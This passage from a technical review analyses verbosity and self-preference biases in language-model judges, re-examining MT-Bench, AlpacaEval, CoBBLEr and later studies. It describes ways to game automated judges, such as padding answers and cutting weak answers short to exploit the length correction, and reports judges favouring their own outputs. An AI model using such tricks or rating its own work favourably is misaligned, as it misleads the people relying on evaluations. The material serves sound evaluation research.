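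A high win rate for longer answers does not by itself show that a judge is biased towards length. In *INSPECTORRAGET*, Fadnis, Patel and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the MT-Bench verdicts with an IBM tool for inspecting evaluation results and found a strong correlation between answer length and win rate. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 usually wrote the longer answer and won, while LLaMA and Alpaca rarely wrote the longer one and usually lost. But LLaMA and Alpaca were also much weaker chatbots, and the same correlation appeared in the human experts' verdicts. The correlation could come from a bias that people and GPT-4 share, or from good chatbots writing more.

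The standard prompt for pairwise comparison makes verbosity bias harder to avoid because it includes instructions to reward detail but ignore length. A judge can't easily follow both, since adding detail makes an answer longer.

### The repetitive-list test

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by adding words that could not improve an answer. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased items before the original ones, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

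One question asks what the central dogma of molecular biology is, which processes it involves and who named it. The original answer explains how genetic information passes from DNA to RNA to proteins, lists transcription and translation, and credits Francis Crick with the name. The padded answer only adds two reworded definitions at the top of the list. GPT-3.5 called the padded answer more detailed and accurate. Claude-v1 described it as fuller and more insightful, and gave it credit for mentioning who coined the term, although the original contains the same sentence. GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the original.

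Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, a failure rate of 91.3%. GPT-4 preferred it in two, or 8.7%. Because the padding adds nothing new, *D* can't be above zero here, and preferring the padded answer is a mistake even for someone who likes detailed answers.

Position bias may have inflated the two high rates. Zheng and colleagues don't mention swapping the order of the answers in this test, and the padded answer comes first in their published example. If it always came first, it was in the position that both weak judges favoured in the position test.

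GPT-4's low failure rate is also uncertain, because two failures in only 23 answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The padding was crude too. In the published example, the added items even have the word "rephrased" in their labels. GPT-4 usually caught outright repetition, but the test can't show how it would treat padding that repeats nothing, such as a generic introduction, a superfluous example or a string of caveats. A judge could pass because it penalizes repetition and still favor longer answers.

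### Longer answers with more errors

In *Style Over Substance* (July 2023), Wu and Aji ran a test with more natural answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general-interest questions from the Vicuna evaluation, then checked and corrected the answers by hand. There were six kinds of answer: correct, with one minor factual error, with about three minor errors, with about three major errors, with spelling mistakes, and with bad grammar. Each kind had one version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

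Wu and Aji compared the 12 answers in every possible pairing, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers judged them all, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which start at 1,000.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
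| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several minor errors, about 50 words | 952 | 873 | 851 | 891 |

All four groups of judges rated the longer version higher for all six kinds of answer. Given the gap between the two correct answers, the Elo formula predicts that GPT-4 would prefer the longer one about 90% of the time, compared with 82% for Claude-1, 68% for the experts and 67% for the crowd workers. The human gaps are smaller partly because people declared more ties.

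These gaps don't prove a bias, because 100 correct words can hold more useful advice than 50. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4, Claude-1 and the crowd workers all rated longer answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, while the experts rated them about equal. The minor errors included invented names and wrong numbers. One answer about stress recommended ten hours of sleep and meditation with a professional called John Zen. Wu and Aji also found cases in which GPT-4 identified major errors in a longer answer and still chose it over a short correct one, though on average it rated such answers well below the correct ones.

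When asked only about accuracy, GPT-4 rated the short correct answer above the longer flawed one, 1158 to 993. When asked only about helpfulness, it rated the longer one higher, 1248 to 1009. GPT-4 had evidently given more weight to helpfulness in its overall verdict, although nobody had asked it to, and a single verdict doesn't reveal that weighting.

Asking about accuracy separately did not entirely remove the advantage of length. GPT-4 still rated the longer version more accurate for all six kinds of answer. This could be reasonable for the flawed answers, since three errors are a larger part of 50 words than of 100. That reasoning doesn't apply to the two correct answers, but the difference for those was only 42 points.

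### Measuring the bias against human choices

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier tests used narrow tasks and did not compare the judges' preference for longer answers with people's. They first had a small Vicuna model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts from MT-Bench, including the Hawaii travel post. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders and almost always preferred the longer one when the difference in word count was large. The researchers pointed out that the longer answers may have been better.

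In October 2023 they therefore proposed using human choices as the standard. They took pairs of conversations from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two, and asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to choose as well. Their measure is

*verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer)*

A judge scores 0 if it disagrees with people equally often whether they chose the shorter or the longer conversation. A positive score means it disagrees more often when they chose the shorter one, and a negative score means the opposite. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4 scored 0.328, so it was about 33 percentage points more likely to disagree with people who chose the shorter conversation than with people who chose the longer one.

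Saito and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more than people do, but this doesn't follow from the score alone. Suppose people and the judge each choose the longer text in 70 of 100 pairs but disagree on 34 pairs, 17 in each direction. The judge then contradicts 17 of the 30 human choices of a shorter text (57%) and 17 of the 70 human choices of a longer one (24%). The score is the difference between these rates, 0.32, although the judge chooses the longer text exactly as often as people do. If both had chosen the longer text in 55 pairs, the same 34 disagreements would give a score of only 0.07.

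The people who labeled HH-RLHF tended to prefer longer texts, so some of GPT-4's score of 0.328 could come from ordinary disagreement with them. A less accurate judge disagrees more often, which raises its score and could explain part of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparing how often the judge and the labelers chose the longer text would show which of them favors length more.

Saito and colleagues also noted that the measure treats a text one word longer the same as one twice as long, so it could miss a bias that appears only at some length differences. They recommended plotting agreement against the difference in length as well.

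### Is it an error to share people's taste for length?

Judges' verdicts often replace human ones in training chatbots. Saito and colleagues argued that because the aim there is to reproduce human feedback, a judge only needs to choose the answer a person would, whether or not a longer answer is more helpful. The *AlpacaFarm* researchers had taken a similar view. They randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers on their data.

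This argument is sound for predicting what people will choose, but much weaker for finding out which answer is better. The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study preferred a longer answer with invented details to a short correct one, probably because they didn't check the facts. A judge that copied their choices would agree with people but reward false statements.

Even a judge meant only to predict human choices can fail once developers optimise against it. At first, longer answers may win partly because they are more complete. If developers then learn that length raises the score, they can make their chatbots wordier without making them more complete, and length stops being a sign of quality. People might tire of the padding while the judge keeps rewarding it. AlpacaEval's creators reached this conclusion after seeing how the leaderboard, which grew out of *AlpacaFarm*, was used. They wrote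 that chatbots could exploit the judge's biases in ways that human biases probably wouldn't allow.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. In the early 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. For each of 805 instructions, the judge gave a probability that the chatbot's answer was better, and the average of these probabilities was the chatbot's win rate.

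Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a prompt could easily change a model's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers is 50% by definition. It rose to 64.3% when they asked the model to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise while keeping all the necessary information. Claude 2.1's win rate was 24.4% with the detailed prompt, 15.7% with the standard prompt and 9.2% with the concise one.

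Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses a logistic regression, which turns a sum of several influences into a probability. For a chatbot *m*, the baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the model is

*P(m beats b) = logistic(A + L + I)*

*A = θₘ − θ_b*

*L = φ · tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / σ)*

*I = (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ*

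where *logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)*. The term *A* is the general difference in strength between the two models. In *L*, the coefficient *φ* describes how much the judge's verdicts on this chatbot vary with length, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further words. The term *I* allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other, with *γₓ* standing for the difficulty of instruction *x*.

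Dubois and colleagues estimate each instruction's difficulty from all the chatbots on the leaderboard together, then fit the other coefficients to each chatbot's verdicts separately, so adding a new chatbot doesn't change the old results. To remove the effect of length, they set the length difference to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, *L* is also 0, and the corrected win rate is the average of *logistic(A + I)* over the instructions, times 100.

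In an invented example, a chatbot is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with *A* = −0.4 and *φ* = 1. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so *L* = tanh(1) = 0.76. There are only two instructions, and the first suits the chatbot better.

| Instruction | *A* | *L* | *I* | Probability of winning | Probability with *L* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.4 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 70.3% | 52.5% |
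| Second | −0.4 | 0.76 | −0.5 | 46.5% | 28.9% |
| Average | | | | 58.4% | 40.7% |

The chatbot seems to beat the baseline, but it loses after the correction. If the judge's verdicts had not varied with length, *φ* would have been zero and the averages before and after the correction would have been the same.

The real leaderboard changed similarly. A GPT-4 version from June 2023 had a win rate of 15.8%, while a Mistral-based open model with answers more than twice as long had 34.9%. After the correction for length, they were nearly level, at 30.2% and 30.0%. In general, proprietary models rose and open models trained on preference data fell, as one would expect if developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

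The correction also made prompting for longer or shorter answers less effective. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate then ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which measures how similarly the two rank models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is some evidence that the judge had relied on length more than the Arena's voters did, since the voters could also see how long the answers were and their votes were not corrected for it. The improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

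The regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If a chatbot's longer answers win because they contain more of what the user needs, *L* includes that advantage too, and the correction removes it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes one wants to compare answers as if they had the same length. That assumption may suit a general leaderboard, but not a test of, say, research reports, where completeness is much of what makes an answer good.

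Correcting for length also created a new way to cheat. A chatbot could cut its bad answers to a few characters and keep only its best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict many wins at equal length. When GPT-4's answers were shortened this way, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced it to 12.2% by penalising large values of *φ*.

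### Newer judges

Judges from 2024 and 2025 vary widely in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which shares its main title with the study by Shi and colleagues, tested five of them between April and June 2025. The main length test used 50 pairs of answers, in which the shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer versions, with instructions to elaborate without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie.

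The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter. Soumik measured it with a minimal prompt, a prompt that required step-by-step analysis, and a combined method that added a five-point rubric and ran each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
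| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the minimal prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Claude's score of −0.12 doesn't establish that it prefers shorter answers. Without ties, that score would mean it chose the longer answer 22 times and the shorter one 28 times, a split that could easily occur by chance.

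Step-by-step analysis did not lower any judge's score, and GPT-4o went from neutral to clearly preferring longer answers. Perhaps listing each answer's merits favors the longer answer because there is more in it to list. The combined method lowered the score only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These corrections can improve a judge in other ways (the combined method raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%), but they do not fix verbosity bias.

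Soumik also tested whether the judges could recognise when a longer answer was more complete. In 25 further pairs, one answer averaged 485 words and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. With the minimal prompt, the judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. So GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured longer answers when the extra length added content, but mostly didn't when it added filler.

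In 16 of the 50 filler pairs, however, the answer meant to be longer was shorter than the original, and Soumik counted whichever answer was longer. No people judged these pairs in the study, so some of the elaborations may have made an answer easier to understand.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found much smaller effects. The researchers paired a good answer with a worse one for 500 mathematics and science questions, then had a language model lengthen an answer without improving it. GPT-4o kept its original verdict in 97.7% of cases, Claude 3.5 in 95.2%, GPT-4 Turbo in 91.5% and Qwen2 72B, the least stable of six judges, in 88.4%. When the comparison was repeated with unchanged answers, the judges kept at least 97% of their verdicts, so the lengthening did cause some reversals. Not all of these favored the longer answer, because some judges penalized excessive length.

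#### Judges that reason before answering

Models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict may show less verbosity bias. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (September 2025), Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues tested this with Qwen 3 4B, a small model whose thinking mode users can turn on and off. They took pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer is known to be better, and had another model pad the worse answer. The judge scored 83.5 with thinking and 73.9 without.

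This shows that the thinking judge did better on padded answers, but not necessarily that it had less verbosity bias, because it was a better judge to begin with. On ordinary RewardBench pairs from the same two categories, hard chat questions and reasoning, it was ahead by about 19 percentage points in each, compared with about 12 and 7 points, respectively, on the padded pairs. The padded pairs came from a smaller sample of questions, so one can't just subtract these figures. Isolating the effect of length would require running both modes on the same pairs with and without padding.

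Soumik's results also give a reason not to generalise from one small model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, had nearly the strongest preference for longer answers of the five judges.

#### Has the bias shrunk?

The best recent judges are clearly less susceptible to padding than GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were in 2023. It is harder to say how much the bias has shrunk, because none of these newer studies repeated the repetitive-list test, and GPT-4 had already passed it in 21 of 23 cases. The variation between model families is better established. The bias scores of Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 differed by 0.56 on the same pairs with the same minimal prompt.

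The bias also appears in models that judge speech. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that listen to two spoken answers, using pairs that people had rated equal. All the models preferred the longer answer more often than the shorter one. Their ranking of the systems still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. Pairs that people rated equal made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias did not favour particular systems. If one system had consistently given longer answers than the others, the bias could have moved it up the ranking.

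### Why the tests disagree

GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3.5 at spotting repetition, but apparently not so much better at resisting length in general. GPT-3.5 failed the repetitive-list test about ten times as often as GPT-4. On the natural conversations that Saito and colleagues used, the two judges' verbosity bias scores were much closer, at 0.428 for GPT-3.5 and 0.328 for GPT-4.

The quality gap between the answers also affects how much verbosity bias a test detects, as with position bias. Ye and colleagues paired good answers with worse ones, so a moderate bias would often have been too small to change the verdict. They gave a similar explanation for why bias generally had weaker effects on their factual questions. Soumik's pairs were supposed to be equal in quality, so even a slight preference for length could decide the winner. The same judge could therefore have a robustness rate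 of 90% on unequal pairs and a bias score of +0.40 on equal ones.

The task and the judging format can even reverse the bias. Saito and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 preferred shorter news summaries when it graded them one at a time for faithfulness and coverage. The preference was much weaker when GPT-4 compared two summaries directly. In Saito and colleagues' own experiment with creative prompts, the relation between length and GPT-4's verdicts varied by prompt, which makes it hard to correct the scores afterwards with a single formula.

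A judge's preference for formatting can also be mistaken for a preference for length. Long answers often have headings, bullet points and bold type, and Soumik found that four of the five judges strongly preferred text formatted this way to plain prose with the same content. Their bias scores for formatting ranged from +0.40 to +0.76, and for the two Gemini models and Claude these were well above the scores for length. A test that compares a long, heavily formatted answer with a short, plain one therefore measures both preferences at once.

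Testing how a judge treats length requires at least two kinds of answer pairs, with formatting held constant. Pairs in which the longer answer adds only filler test whether the judge rewards padding. Pairs in which the longer answer adds necessary information test whether it penalises useful detail. Both kinds are needed because a judge that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair of the first kind right and every pair of the second kind wrong.

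## Self-preference: does a judge favour its own answers?

A judge that often chooses its own answers may be showing self-preference, or it may simply have written the better ones.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the objects around the user before giving its list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. A human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and so did GPT-3.5 as a judge, but GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 could have done so without recognising its answer, because a model trained to mention its limits may also favour answers that do this, whoever wrote them.

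We can therefore write the lead that a judge gives its own answer as *D + t + a*, where *D* is the lead the answer deserves, *t* is what the judge adds because it writes in the style it scores highly, and *a* is what it adds because the answer is its own. Only *a* is favouritism in the strict sense, but *t* can also raise a model's rank when that model is the judge. Most studies measure *t* and *a* together.

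### The evidence from 2023

Zheng and colleagues used human votes to estimate *D*. They compared the win rates each judge gave six models on MT-Bench with the win rates from people, leaving out ties. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" did not conclude that judges prefer their own answers, because the data were limited and the differences small. The judges also favoured some other models more than people did. If GPT-4 overrates all detailed answers, for example, it will overrate its own as well as those of other models. The paper adds that a controlled experiment would be hard to run because one can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

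*G-EVAL* examined a related question, whether a GPT-4 judge prefers summaries by language models to summaries by people. It used news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5 that human annotators had already compared. GPT-4 scored each summary separately and gave GPT-3.5's higher scores on average, even where the annotators had preferred the human-written ones. The researchers suggested that a model may apply the same idea of quality when it writes and when it judges. But they also noted that the annotators had hardly agreed with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement), so the human verdicts were a poor guide to which summary was better. Since GPT-4 had not written any of the summaries, the result could only show a preference for its model family or for machine-written text in general.

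#### The CoBBLEr benchmark

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, September 2023) introduced CoBBLEr, a benchmark for six biases in language-model judges. A set of models, 16 in the final version, answered 50 questions and then judged one another's answers in pairs. Half of the questions came from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and half required several steps of reasoning. The judges saw aliases such as "System Star" instead of the models' names.

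Koo and colleagues tested self-preference by showing each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often a judge chose its own answer both times. GPT-4 did so in 78% of cases and ChatGPT in 58%, against a random baseline of 24%. Their benchmark also covers the effects of answer order, answer length, real model names, irrelevant details and a false claim that most people prefer one of the answers.

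The baseline is about 0.25, because a judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would pick its own answer twice in a row about a quarter of the time. This baseline doesn't control for quality. A fair judge would score 1 if it wrote the best answer to every question and 0 if it always wrote the worst. If its answers were exactly average and its verdicts never depended on the order, it would score about 0.5, so its consistency alone would make it look twice as self-preferring as the baseline.

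Koo and colleagues acknowledged that some models write better answers than others, but gave two reasons to think differences in quality did not explain the results. First, all the models' answers had similar BERTScores, which measure how close a text is in meaning to a reference answer. But two answers can be equally close to a reference even when one is clearly better, as with the older overlap measures.

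The other reason was that several judges preferred their own answers although all had judged the same pool, which suggests that they could not all be right. This argument is stronger, but the overall rates don't show that the judges contradicted each other. If GPT-4 wrote the best answers and ChatGPT the second best, an unbiased ChatGPT would still prefer its own answers to those of 14 of its 15 rivals. Only the pairs that compared GPT-4's answers with ChatGPT's could show that each judge preferred its own answer in the same comparison.

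When the researchers replaced the aliases with real model names, GPT-4's self-preference rate fell from 0.78 to 0.06. But with real names, 79% of GPT-4's verdicts followed the order of the answers, which left few pairs on which it could have chosen its own answer in both orders. The drop therefore doesn't show that names eliminate self-preference.

### Recognition or familiarity

Two explanations of self-preference appeared in 2024. One is that judges favour their own text because they recognise it, which would make authorship itself the cause (*a* in the notation above). The other is that judges favour any text that seems familiar, as their own usually does. This would make self-preference a matter of taste (*t*), and judges should then also favour similar text by other models.

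#### Self-recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested the recognition hypothesis on summaries of news articles. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise the same articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person. In one test they asked the model which summary was better, and in the other they asked which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy. But when shown one summary at a time, it almost always denied having written it, even when it had.

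All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly over the human-written ones. People agreed about the order of the models but had milder preferences. They chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the models' self-preference, especially GPT-4's, was out of proportion to the difference in quality.

If a judge chooses GPT-4's summaries more often than people do, the gap can come from the judge's consistency as well as from bias. Suppose GPT-4's summary is slightly better every time. People who often disagree about small differences might choose it 57% of the time, while a fair and very consistent judge would choose it every time.

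The main experiment changed how well the models recognised their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could pick them out with over 90% accuracy. Across versions of the models, self-preference rose roughly in line with self-recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, followed the same pattern, which Panickssery and colleagues took as evidence that the relation was not a side effect of the training.

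The researchers cautioned that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference, because a third factor could drive both. For example, a model that finds its own text easier to predict might use that ease as a cue both when asked which summary it wrote and when asked which is better.

Panickssery and colleagues tested the cause more directly by telling the judges who had written each summary, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the labels swapped. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either. So a label can sometimes change a verdict, but this doesn't show that judges infer authorship without one.

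#### Low perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity instead, which they measured by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*,

*perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)*

Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and one that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Chatbots mostly write tokens to which they assign high probability, so their own answers tend to have low perplexity for them.

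Before testing this explanation, Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference against human votes from Chatbot Arena. Their score is

*self-preference = P(judge agrees | people chose its answer) − P(judge agrees | people chose the other answer)*

GPT-4 scored 0.520, the highest of eight judges. The score comes from these verdicts:

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
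|---|---|---|
| People chose GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People chose the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs in the first row and 42.5% of those in the second. The gap between these rates exaggerates the bias, because the score has the same form and the same flaw as the verbosity measure of Saito and colleagues. People chose GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of these pairs, and GPT-4 chose it in 89.9%, a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. If the 268 disagreements had split evenly, so that GPT-4 chose itself exactly as often as people did, the score would still have been 0.41.

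The 160 disagreements in GPT-4's favour outnumber the 108 against it by more than chance would readily explain. GPT-4 may be biased towards its own answers, or the human votes may contain more random errors than GPT-4's verdicts. Random errors pull a win rate towards 50%, so a more accurate judge would choose the stronger model more often than people do.

The perplexity test itself provides stronger evidence. Wataoka and colleagues took six open models, calculated how much more predictable one answer in each pair was than the other, and compared each model's choices with people's. Most of the judges tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. For a given difference in perplexity, most also chose other models' answers about as often as their own, which is consistent with judges favouring familiar text regardless of who wrote it.

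The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the test leaves out the judge with the highest self-preference score. One of the six, an Open Assistant model, preferred predictable text more strongly than people did, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. A preference for predictable text may be common without always being strong enough to make a judge favour its own answers overall.

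### Separating merit from bias with checkable answers

Human votes and preferences are noisy estimates of an answer's quality, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers. These were 500 mathematics problems with known solutions, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a set of programming tasks that could be checked by running tests. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

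The researchers focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and defined two measures:

*legitimate share = pairs where the judge chose its own correct answer / pairs where it chose its own answer*

*harmful rate = pairs where the judge chose its own wrong answer / pairs where its own answer was wrong*

The best judges were usually right when they chose their own answer, but they often chose it even when it was wrong. On the mathematics problems, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were correct (its legitimate share). But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time (its harmful rate). Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 pairs, and the judge's own answer is the correct one in 90. If it chooses its own answer in 88 of those 90 pairs and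 in 8 of the other 10, its legitimate share is 92% (88 of 96) and its harmful rate is 80%.

Chen and colleagues found that models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90. Much of a strong model's preference for its own answers was thus justified. However, the stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates on mathematics and MMLU.

#### The sanity check of 2026

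A high harmful rate does not prove self-preference either. A judge that has got a problem wrong is likely to misunderstand it again when judging, and might then accept the same mistake from anyone. In January 2026 Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They kept the question and the better answer the same but replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer by another model. Their measure is

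*excess = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)*

If a judge is merely confused by the question, both probabilities should be high and the excess close to zero. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. The table gives some of the results.

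| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess (percentage points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mathematics | 42.7% | 1.4 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 | 145 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | XSum summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

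Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant preference, and 44% showed none or a negative one. On news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had found strong self-preference, GPT-4's result turned negative, meaning it was more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for its own.

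That result depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior, so it is less secure than the results for mathematics. Individual results also varied widely around the average of 10.4%. About a third of the preference remained for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics and for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, and larger models still tended to show more of it than smaller ones.

The control may also remove too much. If the substitute answer comes from a similar model, it may be almost as familiar to the judge as its own. Subtracting one probability from the other would then cancel out a preference for familiar text, one of the two preferences researchers had suspected. A small excess is therefore good evidence against a preference for the judge's own text, but weaker evidence against a preference for similar text.

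Roytburg and colleagues also questioned a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason at length before their verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that judges that did this were less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With the new control, step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases, but Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more when they used it.

### Current judges

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers studying newer judges have had to hold quality constant in other ways. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (April 2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 questions, then paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale.

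They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer in pairs written by other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the weakest, choosing its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%.

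Yang and colleagues intended the subtraction to remove general tastes in style, but it can't fully do so. Either answer in a pair could be the designated one, so the baseline should be about half of the judge's consistent verdicts, whatever the judge's tastes. A judge that likes long answers and writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself. The negative results could also mean that GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Claude's answers and that Claude was right to choose the others.

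#### The same answer, ranked by different judges

Another way to cancel quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, in random order and without names. The measure is

*rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model*

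A value of 1 means a model placed its own answer one place higher than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Share of rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
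| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column shows the kind of figure CoBBLEr reported, but it would be misleading here. The Qwen judges rarely ranked their own answers first, but they still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest.

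Comparing judges by rank bias is risky, however, because a judge can't raise its own answers above first place. The other judges placed Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and its bias of 0.97 was almost the largest possible. The other judges gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answers an average rank of about 4.7, so it could have raised them by about 3.7 places.

In the main test, the judges scored five criteria before ranking the answers. When Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria on 100 of the questions and asked only for an overall ranking, the average bias was 1.26 places, practically the same as in the main test. This result is the closest to the single-score judging of 2023.

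Comparing judges on the same answer removes differences in quality between answers, but the other judges' average still doesn't establish the answer's true quality. A judge may rank its own answer higher than the others do because it detects a merit they miss, or because it repeats a factual error it made when writing the answer. Doctors' verdicts could help distinguish these cases, but the researchers had not finished collecting them.

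#### Model families

Models from the same family share training data and habits, so a judge might also favour answers from its own family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested family preference separately, with judges that never saw their own answers. They used models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and collected 9,312 verdicts.

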